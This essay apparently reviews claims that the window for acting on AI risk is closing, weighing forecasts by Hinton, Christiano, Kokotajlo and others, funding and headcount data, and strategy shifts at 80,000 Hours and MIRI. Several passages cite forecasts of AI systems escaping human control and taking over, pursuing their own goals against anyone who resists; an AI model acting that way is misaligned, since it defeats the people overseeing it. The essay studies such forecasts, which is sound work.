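*Europe 2031*, a scenario that European AI researchers released in June 2026, falls somewhere in between. It ends with the United States threatening to cut off Europe's computing power unless it gains control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. *Europe 2031* argues that Europe will lose the ability to shape its future unless it embarks "now" on the most ambitious political agenda in its post-war history. The scenario includes a dated event, but an event in 2031 doesn't by itself explain why Europe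 must start in 2026.

People who make window claims often give the date of the danger but leave out the payoff lag, which is how long the action takes to work. If the danger is expected in 2031, only an action that takes five years to work would have to start in 2026.

A reason for acting now also has to apply to the specific action proposed. *Slowing AI*, a series of posts on delaying dangerous AI, lists ways in which the period shortly before critical models are deployed might differ from today. Researchers would have more powerful models to work with, governments would be more aware of the risks, and new windows might open. But more people would also be trying to influence events, so each would have less influence. The series concludes that time is, roughly speaking, more valuable in that period, but that nobody knows by how much, even for a particular goal. A safety researcher who wants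 realistic models to test would gain from most of these changes, while someone founding a university department would gain from few of them.

### From "final crunch time" to "maybe a year"

People have made claims about crunch time for years, but the meaning of the phrase has changed. A 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, used "final crunch time" for the last few months or years before the deadline for solving alignment, and plain "crunch time" for the whole century. The author assumed that people would do most alignment work in the final stretch, and asked how to prepare for it. The suggestions included securing researchers' access to leading AI systems, studying useful fields in advance and finding out how much rest makes people most productive.

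The author argued that a future window was a reason to prepare early, including through slow work. One commenter asked who would decide that crunch time had begun, and worried that people might otherwise spend much of it arguing about whether to declare it. By January 2025, crunch time might already have started, according to the forum post that told readers to discount multi-year plans.

Amodei's statements in this period were mostly about what AI would be able to do. In February 2025, in a passage Ord quotes in his Forethought essay, he wrote that AI systems would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He did not tie this forecast to any action, but it is easy to check. If no such systems exist by the start of 2031, that will count heavily against him.

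In 2026 Amodei increasingly called for action. In January he published a 38-page essay warning of damage to civilisation unless people intervened quickly (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By June he was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) appeared two days later.

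On 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, privately briefed members of Congress. Asked how long they had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026)). His claim has all four parts, at least loosely. He wanted lawmakers to slow AI down within about a year because, in his view, AI was already designing better AI and would otherwise get out of control. But "maybe" could mean a 20 per cent chance or an 80 per cent chance, and these would justify very different plans.

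Two months later he was citing other dates. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* reported him saying that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and that it was "terrifying" to hear the researcher Paul Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. The statements can be reconciled, because if safeguards take two years to build and AI may escape control in three, lawmakers have one year to start. Still, someone who had concluded in September that only a year was left should not have been so shocked by 18 months in November.

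Christiano gave the most complete claim of the group. He helped invent the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In three public lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as one person against the US military (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

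In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano proposes that AI development begin slowing down immediately. He argues that AI is about to start automating AI research, and that companies and governments don't yet have the security and rules they would need to slow down later. He admits that his probabilities are subjective, but anyone who disagrees with him can say which part of the argument they reject.

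### What quiet years can show

A critic may point out that people have been saying for years that time is running out, and conclude that they are biased towards urgency. How strongly this repetition supports that conclusion depends on how confident the earlier claims were.

Suppose someone says every year that there is a 10 per cent chance of the window closing within 12 months. By this estimate, the chance that it stays open for five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so five years of warnings followed by nothing are more likely than not. If the person instead gave a 50 per cent chance each year, the chance of five such years would be only 3 per cent.

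| Chance of closing each year | Chance of five quiet years | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 4% | 82% | 66% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

If an observer initially thought the 10 per cent and 50 per cent claims were equally likely to be right, then after five quiet years they should give the 50 per cent claim only a 5 per cent chance. If they had instead started with equal confidence in the 10 per cent claim and a 1 per cent claim, the same five years would leave the 10 per cent claim with a 38 per cent chance. It would take about 33 quiet years to count as strongly against the 10 per cent claim as five do against the 50 per cent claim.

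If there is no AI takeover by November 2027, Christiano's critics will have learned very little, because he gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance. They could still argue that his 10 per cent estimate for a takeover was too high, but they would need other evidence.

Repetition also can't show why a confident claim failed. Someone who has said every year for five years that the window had an even chance of closing that year has probably made a bad forecast, which is a different mistake from overweighting urgency.

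The calculation assumes that everyone can tell whether the window has closed. An AI takeover as Christiano defines it would be hard to miss, but people might not notice when the chance to regulate AI ends. In 2028, a campaigner could say that the window had closed unnoticed in 2027, or that a little time remained after all. If the campaigner could say either of these things no matter what happened, quiet years can't count against the claim. This makes the claim weaker, because no evidence could support it either.

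Repetition of these claims is also hard to interpret because many different people make them. For example, 20 experts could each predict a different closing date between 2022 and 2041, never change it, and issue warnings only in the two years before it. The public would then hear warnings almost continuously for 20 years. At least 19 of the dates would be wrong, so the public would have good reason to distrust any single warning, but not to conclude that the experts kept postponing their dates. To show that an expert did postpone, a critic has to follow that person's statements over time.

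### When the risk is rising

If the yearly risk that a window will close is growing, each warning can be better founded than the last, even though the window stayed open after every earlier one. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent in the first year and doubles every year after that. The window has a 73 per cent chance of staying open through the first four years. A warning in the fifth year then concerns a 32 per cent risk, 16 times the risk in the first.

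Christiano's own figures have risen. In September 2026 he gave a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Those figures already imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years. By November his estimate for the next year was about 10 per cent.

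Anyone can claim that risk is rising, so the claim needs evidence that others can check. Christiano cited a test built from freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems had completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier, and he said they now completed about 40 per cent. He also said that AI had advanced further in mathematics during October than in the previous ten years. He had previously put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at 50 per cent, and had raised it to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data behind this estimate.

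That last change is too small to explain the increase in his takeover estimate. If the risk of takeover rose in proportion to the chance of sustained acceleration, it would have gone from 4 to about 5 per cent. The rest must come from other evidence, differences between the questions he was answering, or a change of mood, and it isn't clear from his account which. Infobae also reports his complaint that companies hold the most important information. It reports that three METR researchers spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion to his, but could not publish the results. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the case for rising risk on trust.

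### Forecasts that moved both ways

Past forecasts only partly fit the pattern that constant alarm might produce, in which people keep announcing that AI is a few years away and postpone the date whenever it fails to arrive.

Ord reproduces a graph of forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Over five years, the average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5. The predicted date therefore moved about 40 years earlier. If people had simply been postponing the date, the remaining time would have stayed about the same. Surveys of AI researchers show a smaller shift in the same direction, with timelines shortening by about 30 per cent between 2022 and 2023.

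Kokotajlo's record looks more like postponement at first. A few years before Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 for AI that could do 99 per cent of remote jobs. By March 2026, it was 2030 for AI that matched top experts at almost everything. If the first forecast dates from about 2023, each forecast was for about four years ahead. The harder threshold may explain part of the change, but Ord also says that Kokotajlo's timelines had lengthened.

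Even a forecast date that stays four years away isn't proof of bias. Someone who thinks the event has a constant chance of about 16 per cent each year will always have a median forecast four years ahead, and should expect about a 59 per cent chance that three years pass without it. In any case, the pattern ended in November 2026, when Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecast sharply earlier.

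So he moved his forecast later when AI progress seemed slower than he had expected, and earlier when it seemed faster. Erdil, who started with much later dates, has moved his forecast earlier since 2023. Constant alarm alone doesn't explain why one of the best-known forecasters of early dates would spend two or three years telling people they had more time, or why a sceptic would move towards him.

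This is only moderate evidence of good judgement. Random changes of mind would also go in both directions, and forecasters who read one another's work might converge without learning anything about AI. Scoring many old forecasts against what happened would be a better test, but the most important forecasts concern years that haven't come yet. The comparison also covers only people who publish probabilities, so it would miss campaigners who raised the alarm every year without stating one.

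### Windows for planning and windows for persuasion

A person deciding how to spend the next five years needs the whole distribution of possible dates. A campaigner with ten minutes to speak to a minister may prefer to give a single year, because it is easier to remember and makes action harder to postpone. This becomes a problem when other people plan their careers around the campaigner's year.

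By the time Kokotajlo and his co-writers were working on *AI 2027*, 2027 had become an illustrative early date instead of his median, yet many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Similarly, Christiano spoke in his lectures of a high risk within three years, and within days a newspaper in Romania ran a headline saying that AI could take control of the world in three years.

Speakers may also have financial reasons to stress urgency. Infobae relays a comment by the website Gizmodo that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. A motive for exaggerating is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the window is real, since people would raise money for a genuine emergency too.

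In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Konrad Seifert doubts that urgency even persuades. An acquaintance urged him to tell diplomats that humanity could be finished in two or three years unless they agreed to a treaty. Seifert replied that officials constantly hear such warnings from thousands of scientists with detailed forecasts of dozens of catastrophes. Because people have trouble grasping differences in scale, the problems all look serious, complicated and about equally large.

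Seifert thinks officials take their priorities from a few close confidants or a team of perhaps 15 to 50 people. A team that changed course whenever an outsider raised an alarm would soon fall apart, so the teams that last are good at resisting such pressure. Most officials also believe they are already working as hard as they can. They lack a clear understanding of the threat and what to do about it, which an outsider can provide only after earning their trust. Seifert recommends helping them with the next step they need approved, even if it is only loosely related to AI. He still thinks urging can be appropriate with people one knows well, or when losing the relationship would be an acceptable risk.

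If Seifert is right, influencing governments takes longer than many campaigners assume. Someone who expects AI in three years would have less reason to start by approaching officials they have never met, and more reason to support people those officials already trust. But Seifert is reasoning from experience, and he doesn't compare officials who heard urgent warnings with similar officials who received practical help.

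At the Dublin summit, Hinton addressed the 27 leaders, but the conversation soon turned to who should represent the EU in peace talks over Ukraine, according to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, had said on arrival that there were "much more important things" than AI. This roughly fits Seifert's picture of officials who already have too many emergencies, although Kulbergs spoke before hearing Hinton.

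*The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues instead that Ukraine took priority because its consequences are immediate, while those of AI are 10 to 20 years away. This would support campaigners who want to make the danger feel closer. The summit is not enough evidence to choose between the two explanations, partly because reports differ on what the leaders heard. Știrile ProTV reports that Hinton warned them of a takeover within three years, but Antena 3 reports a 10 to 20 per cent risk of extinction over the coming decades.

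*Europe 2031* is better evidence that a story with specific dates can win attention. Members of the European Parliament read it, and it informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another piece of AI pilled speculative fiction has gone dangerously viral*, which drew on reporting by the Guardian. Seifert might reply that it succeeded because of its detail. He accepts that officials need detailed scenarios, and this one was about European companies and choices. Its authors share some of his diagnosis. They admit they told people in Brussels, Paris and Berlin that Europe must act urgently, when policymakers face urgent problems every day.

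Ord thinks most people hear a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they hear it as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027. He worries that if AI takes much longer, the people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence by the time they need it most.

A small calculation shows when that cost matters. Suppose campaigners can make two attempts to pass a law, the second only if AI hasn't arrived by then. Without naming a year, they have a 10 per cent chance the first time and 40 per cent the second. Naming a year doubles the first chance to 20 per cent, but damages their reputation if the year passes quietly and halves the second chance to 20 per cent. If *s* is the probability that AI hasn't arrived before the second attempt, their overall chance of success is:

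without a named year: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × *s*

with a named year: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × *s*

The two are equal when *s* is 50 per cent. On these invented figures, naming a year helps only if AI is more likely than not to arrive before the second attempt. Campaigners who hold broad timelines should therefore be more careful about naming years than those who are confident that AI is close.

The usual reply is that institutions ignore risks that have no date, but the Paris AI summit is poor evidence that nearer dates would have held their attention. When governments first met to discuss AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, they worried about human extinction. Fifteen months later, the Paris declaration mentioned safety only three times, and the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about it (The Week's *The AI arms race*). Attention had faded quickly, even though politicians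 in Paris had heard some very near dates. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* points out that the heads of leading AI companies were warning at the time that artificial general intelligence might be in sight.

Campaigners can often use a date the institution has already set. If they tell an official that leaders will discuss AI on 5 February 2027, the official can confirm it in a minute, and the campaigners won't lose credibility if the date passes without a catastrophe. But this works only once a subject is on the agenda, and EU leaders took four years after the launch of ChatGPT to hold their first summit on AI.

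## Whether urgency has displaced slower work in AI safety

Warnings that time is short can change what people do, whether or not they are sound. If these warnings have led people to abandon slow work that was worth more, this should show up in what funders pay for, whom organisations hire and which projects they end.

### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out is the loss of work that people would otherwise have done, because the money, staff or attention it needed went to something else. For slow work, the loss is:

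slow work people would have done without the turn to near-term work − slow work they actually did

Crowding out is easier to allege than to measure, because nobody can observe how much slow work would have been done without the urgency. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI safety, including $40 million on slow work. Three years later they spend $300 million a year, including $60 million on slow work. The share of slow work has halved, but its budget has grown by half.

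If total funding would have reached $300 million anyway, with slow work keeping its 40 per cent share, slow work would have received $120 million, so it has lost $60 million. But most of the new money may have come from donors who gave only because they thought AI was close. Without them, slow work might have received $50 million, in which case the alarm brought it an extra $10 million.

Even if funders did move $60 million away from slower work, they were right to do so if the money does more good in near-term projects.

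Slow work is also hard to identify. A six-month project to test a new model may train two junior researchers who stay in the field for decades. If an analyst classifies such projects as near-term because of their stated purpose, a shift towards them will look like a loss of training, even though it may be a gain.

The size of any loss depends on how much people's plans vary with their timelines. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, written by a policy researcher at OpenAI in 2022, argued that most of the necessary actions are the same across a reasonable range of timelines, including getting serious regulation started, placing competent people in companies and governments, and doing basic safety research. A technical researcher replied that their own work would change a great deal. They would scale up the best existing methods if they had five years left, look for new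 concepts if they had ten, and spend more time on mentoring and field-building if they had twenty. They guessed that 25 to 50 per cent of safety researchers would also find better timeline estimates useful for choosing problems. If both are right, urgency is more likely to have displaced slow technical research than slow policy work.

To measure crowding out, an analyst would need several years of data on spending, hiring or projects, sorted by how long the work takes to produce results, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The analyst could make that estimate by comparing funders who shortened their timelines in different years. If each funder backed fewer slow projects soon after changing its forecast, while those that had not yet changed theirs continued as before, the new forecast would probably be the cause.

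### Totals and topics, but no payoff lags

No funder's report, field survey or research review from 2025 or 2026 appears to sort work by how long it takes to pay off. Ord wrote that the full portfolio is hard to know, and a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that someone analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. The existing data still make some versions of the claim that urgency has displaced slower work less plausible.

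Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has long been the field's main philanthropic funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Even if all the 2024 money went to slow work, about 17 per cent of the 2026 money would match it, so an outright cut to slow work is unlikely. The foundation also didn't have to take the money from other causes, since its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

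Coefficient Giving's first reason for speeding up is shorter timelines. Its second is that more donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the money well. If so, urgency is a reason to do slow work, because building an organisation has to start early. The foundation also has a team that plans for AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines.

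A quick grant can pay for slow work. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He will use it to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and most of the institute's effect will probably take years to appear.

But the foundation says its main constraint is staff time. A grantmaker who spends a week on an urgent proposal can't spend that week on a slow one, so slow projects could lose out even while their budget grows. An outsider couldn't detect this without knowing which proposals the staff turned down or never got round to reading.

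Headcounts have a similar gap. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and non-technical staff, including those in policy and advocacy, rose from 100 to 500. Its list of organisations by topic has eight people at active organisations devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Three organisations that test AI systems, all started in 2023, have 100 people in total.

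This contrast suggests that slow theoretical work is now a small part of the field, but it doesn't show that testing displaced it. The people who test models may never have wanted to do theory, and the governments that pay for some of the tests might not have paid for theory. The counts are also rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while the list has 10. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics.

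*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) uses a database of 323 events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. "Foundations and strategy", a category that includes agent foundations and broad research on global risks, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. But the first period has only 9 events, while the last has 82, not counting grants. The percentages therefore represent about six events in nine years and about five in two and a half years, so the yearly number roughly tripled even though the share fell.

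Even the tripling may not be real, because the database covers recent years in much more detail, but it does show how misleading a falling share can be. The *Genealogy* also offers a different explanation for the decline of agent foundations: donors stopped finding it convincing once AI progress was coming from large neural networks, which the theory largely ignored. Donors could have made that judgement about the work's usefulness even if they expected AI in 2060.

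*A Genealogy of AI Safety* records $764 million in individual grants, of which $326 million went to field-building, more than to any other category. Field-building would include much of what Ord calls slow work, but it also includes the British government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which the headcount lists as an organisation that tests models. Counting the whole $326 million as slow work would therefore greatly overstate slow work's share of the funding.

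Counts of research output probably understate slower work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links by research approach, and lists 65 outputs in its theory section and 183 in its section on evaluating AI systems. The reviewers say they mostly capture work that is easy to write up, and a slow project may have nothing to list for years.

The review gives little sign that quick work has replaced slow work in research on the inner workings of neural networks. Some researchers in this field have given up on explaining the networks completely and instead use simpler tools on immediate safety problems. The review lists three outputs for that approach and 33 for attempts to reverse-engineer the networks' mechanisms. These totals cover only one year, so they can't show whether the balance is changing.

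The reviewers also hoped the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), would help funders see what others had already funded and how much they had spent, but wrote that "this proves to be hard".

### 80,000 Hours turns towards AGI

Two organisations have publicly explained why they changed course, and both mentioned time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and to do less to build the effective altruism community. It kept its existing articles online and its job board open to other causes, but set a higher bar for listing those jobs.

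Its reasons were that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was a "window of opportunity" before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the forecast strengthened a preference it already held.

80,000 Hours did face a trade-off in some of its work. It explained that writing articles on other subjects would mean writing fewer on AGI, whereas advertising other jobs took little away from finding AGI jobs. It named organisations that could do some of the work it was giving up, including Probably Good, which also gives career advice. The overall loss of such work may therefore be smaller than the drop in 80,000 Hours' own output.

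Most of the work the organisation dropped was on other causes, and that work may be fast or slow. Community building is the clearest example of slow work it dropped. Its narrower focus may also attract fewer readers who come for advice on global poverty and move into AI years later. But it went ahead with one slow project, releasing its career guide as a book through a traditional publisher, because the text was nearly ready and it expected the book to reach more people.

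The best evidence of bias is that 80,000 Hours kept the same strategy when its forecast changed. Its original announcement (80,000 Hours, 2025) said that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030. In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", and explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. On those figures, a project that pays off by 2030 has a better than even chance of doing so before AGI arrives.

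A delay of a few years does little to weaken 80,000 Hours' other reasons for focusing on AI, and AGI in 2033 would still be close enough to justify that focus for anyone who already thought AI the most important problem. An organisation motivated only by how soon AGI might arrive might have reconsidered. A reasoned forecast, combined with that earlier ranking, explains the decision better than a bias towards short windows does. It would be more worrying if 80,000 Hours had turned away slow work on AI that its own forecast favoured, but its statement gives no example of this. It did advise readers to consider whether to shorten their "impact-payoff horizons", which could discourage slow work if they do so without estimating how much the deadline matters.

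A forum user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. When it announced its strategy, the organisation had promised only to look for signs that the plan was going wrong. Without a published threshold, outsiders will find it hard to know whether 80,000 Hours is keeping its strategy because of the evidence or out of habit.

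### MIRI moves from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, specialised in theory. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI continued some research, but a member of its communications team said in a forum thread started by Roko (2024) that it was doing "much less than before".

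Time was part of the reason MIRI moved away from alignment research. It thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In late 2023 it had asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI, and their median answer was nine years away. That is soon, but it would reduce the expected value of an eight-year research project by only about half. An organisation that otherwise expected its research to succeed would not usually give it up for that reason alone.

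MIRI had stopped expecting its research to succeed several years earlier. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public took the danger of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Either the poorer prospects for its research or the better prospects for the alternative could have justified the move, even if timelines had not changed.

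MIRI's turn to policy did not replace slow work with fast work, since treaties between rival governments take years. MIRI admitted that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but it chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It also saw policy partly as a way to give researchers more time. A worldwide halt to AI development is very different from the small, expiring tasks in the mere urgency experiments.

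The decision could still be wrong. In a note to the update, a staff member disagreed with it overall, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should do more technical work useful to regulators. One forum commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage others from technical research. If that happened, the loss of slow work would extend well beyond MIRI's staff and would not appear in its accounts.

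The same discussion contains a small example of how urgency can keep slow work from starting. A reader asked why MIRI published its main views on a forum instead of in academic journals, which might persuade a wider audience. Another answered that academic publishing was ten to a hundred times slower than placing an article in the press. A third pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades. That was enough time to publish many journal articles, even though starting one would have seemed too slow at almost any point in that period.

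Both organisations were explaining decisions they had already made, so their statements are better evidence of the reasons they thought respectable than of all their motives. A bias could have affected how seriously they looked for slower alternatives, and a strategy document would not record that. The statements do show that each organisation had reasons that would make sense to someone without the bias.

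### Slow projects that had time to pay off

Ord claims that specialists may underrate slow work, and he supports this with examples of slow projects that succeeded. His list in the Forethought essay includes founding fields, writing books, completing a PhD, doing foundational research, making a major career change and training promising students.

One of Ord's examples is his book *The Precipice*, which he hesitated to write because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done, because so many people working on the biggest risks tell him it inspired them. Another example is AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

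Other figures support the second example. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that 45 researchers listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows governance grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Much of this growth followed the release of ChatGPT, which Dafoe and his colleagues didn't cause. Some of these researchers would probably have taken up the subject anyway once governments began asking for advice. The founders' contribution may have been to give governments researchers to consult several years sooner, which is valuable but less than creating the whole field.

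The evidence for the influence of *The Precipice* has a similar weakness, because people the book inspired have more reason to seek out its author than people who read it and did nothing. Some of those it inspired might have taken up the same work after reading another book.

As with Giving What We Can, Ord chose only successes. MIRI's 2017 research programme was also slow work, but its leaders gave up on it after about three years. OpenAI's Superalignment team may be another failure he left out. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024, after two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Both projects ended for reasons other than advanced AI arriving before the work was finished.

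Past projects can't tell us much about the danger of being too late, because transformative AI has not yet arrived. As of 2026, every earlier project has had time, including those whose founders were taking a serious risk. Their having had time doesn't show that the risk was small. Ord's examples show that a fear of running out of time can deter someone from excellent work, but his case for starting such work now has to rest on his forecast.

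How much the missing failures matter depends on the size of the successes. On Ord's forecast, five-year projects must be worth, on average, 1.25 times as much as immediate work to match it. That requires 1 in 40 to succeed if each success is worth 50 times as much as immediate work, or 1 in 4 if each is worth five times as much. Ord's examples suggest that the largest successes are very large, but nobody appears to have counted how many similar projects began in the same years and what became of them. A fair count would also need to include near-term work, because its failures, such as policy briefings that no official read, are missing from the success stories too.

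## Proposed checks and what each would correct

A funder or researcher can guard against overweighting urgency without first knowing how common the bias is in AI safety. Some of the checks come from people who write about AI timelines, and others are inferred from experiments. They correct different errors, and nobody appears to have tested any of them on people choosing work on AI risk.

### Planning over a range of dates

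Ord proposes planning over the whole distribution of possible arrival dates for transformative AI, which corrects the mistake of treating one year as a deadline. *Timelines to what?* gives the example of a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. From graduation through 2036, the degree makes each year of work 40 per cent more effective. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it would be equally good, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years without the degree.

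tlevin then replaces the single date with Greenblatt's estimates of when the decisions that matter most will happen, 15 per cent of them before 2029 and 45 per cent in 2029–2036. Skipping the degree scores 15 + 45 = 60. Taking it gives up the first period but raises the second to 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree wins narrowly.

But tlevin also assumes that work achieves three times as much before 2029 as in the following eight years. Skipping the degree then scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, far more than taking it, and would score higher with any multiple above 1.2. The multiple of 3 comes from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question, and tlevin warns that it could be totally wrong.

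Planning over a distribution can therefore favour near-term work. It is useful because people have to state the deciding assumption, so others can challenge it. But someone who has already made up their mind can usually find a multiple that supports their choice.

As a shortcut, Delaney suggests planning for the date by which AI has a 30 per cent chance of having arrived. That date is around 2033 on Ord's forecast and early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast. The shortcut hedges somewhat against early arrival, but Delaney calls it very simplistic. Anyone who treated the date as a deadline would reject projects due to finish just after it, even though they have almost a 70 per cent chance of finishing before AI arrives.

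### Keeping a share for slow work

Grants that each look reasonable can add up to a bad portfolio. Ten grantmakers with one grant each might all choose near-term projects, and none of them would notice that nothing was due to produce results after 2033. In his Forethought essay, Ord asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider the portfolio as a whole, and says it should include some work that helps if AI arrives late.

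He doesn't say how much, but a foundation could follow his advice by reserving a share of its funding. Each year, it could sort its grants by how long they take to produce results and set a minimum share for those that take five years or more.

The case for reserving money now is that some slow work loses value if it starts late. Forethought gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which will probably take a long time. Another example is supporting political candidates for state or junior national offices, who need years to reach more influential offices.

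No experiment supports a particular minimum share. Even tlevin's weights, which strongly favour early dates, put about a third of the total on the years after 2032. But tlevin isn't sure the field's current effort differs much from what those weights imply, so a minimum might change little.

A quota could also lead applicants to describe their work differently. A group seeking money for a six-month test of AI models might call it the first stage of a ten-year programme. Staff might approve weak long-term projects to fill the quota.

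### Dividing the work between people

Two people with the same forecast can sensibly plan for different dates. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Planning this way would correct the mistake of copying prominent people who are right to hurry for reasons that don't apply to everyone else.

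Suppose an official and a student both think AI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. The official could achieve 10 units by preparing for early arrival if AI comes early, or 5 by preparing for late arrival if it comes late. Preparing for early arrival is therefore worth 4 units on average, and preparing for late arrival is worth 3. For the student, the payoffs are 1 and 6, so the averages are 0.4 and 3.6.

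The numbers are invented, but the student's position is common. One LessWrong reader of the Forethought essay found Ord's argument heartening because people who are young or have few resources can do little about very early AI beyond desperate measures, but can still prepare for longer timelines.

This division could fail if everyone with experience works only on the next two years, since students need experienced people to train them. Roles also change, and a student in 2026 might be an official by 2034. People who join AI companies to prepare for early arrival may also help bring it about. Another reader of the Forethought essay complained that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early AI to justify advancing the technology themselves.

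To divide the work well, people need to know what others are doing. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns, and a rating of high, medium or low in each cell. A project rated high in every column would suit someone very unsure about dates. Comparing the ratings with current effort would also show which valuable projects have too few people.

### Abilities to keep during an emergency

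Individuals can neglect slow work in their own lives, for example by giving up study, exercise or friendships because they see AI risk as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon advised people to keep most of these. Skipping sleep may help with a problem that must be solved in five hours, but it is likely to make people less productive over a year.

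Her main reason was that she thought people had a poor understanding of how to make AI safe, not that AI might be far away. She thought the period of highest risk could come in a couple of years or in more than thirty. When nobody knows which narrow task will help, she thought, general abilities are the better investment. She suspected that many people who were exhausting themselves on one approach could contribute at least as much by building those abilities, even over five years.

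She wanted people to keep investing in things such as scientific and engineering knowledge, experience of finishing projects together, and a habit of honesty that lets people trust one another's words. The projects need not concern AI, and her examples include films, books and buildings. She also wanted people to keep their hobbies and hopes for a family. She was more hesitant about machine learning skills, because spreading them might leave less time before AI arrives.

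Salamon relied on her own observations, including people who told her that working on AI safety had left them unable to have serious hobbies. She called some of her opinions hard to justify. Her argument is also weaker for someone with a well-understood job, such as fixing a known security flaw before a model's release. Because almost any pastime can build some general ability, people could use her advice to defend whatever they already wanted to do.

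### Writing down payoffs and deciding the order

One possible check, inferred from the mere urgency experiments, is to write each option's payoff beside its deadline. In those experiments, reminding participants of the payoffs weakened the effect. Zhu gave looser advice for daily life, telling the Press Herald that people should think about outcomes before rushing into a decision, for instance by asking whether a phone call is really important.

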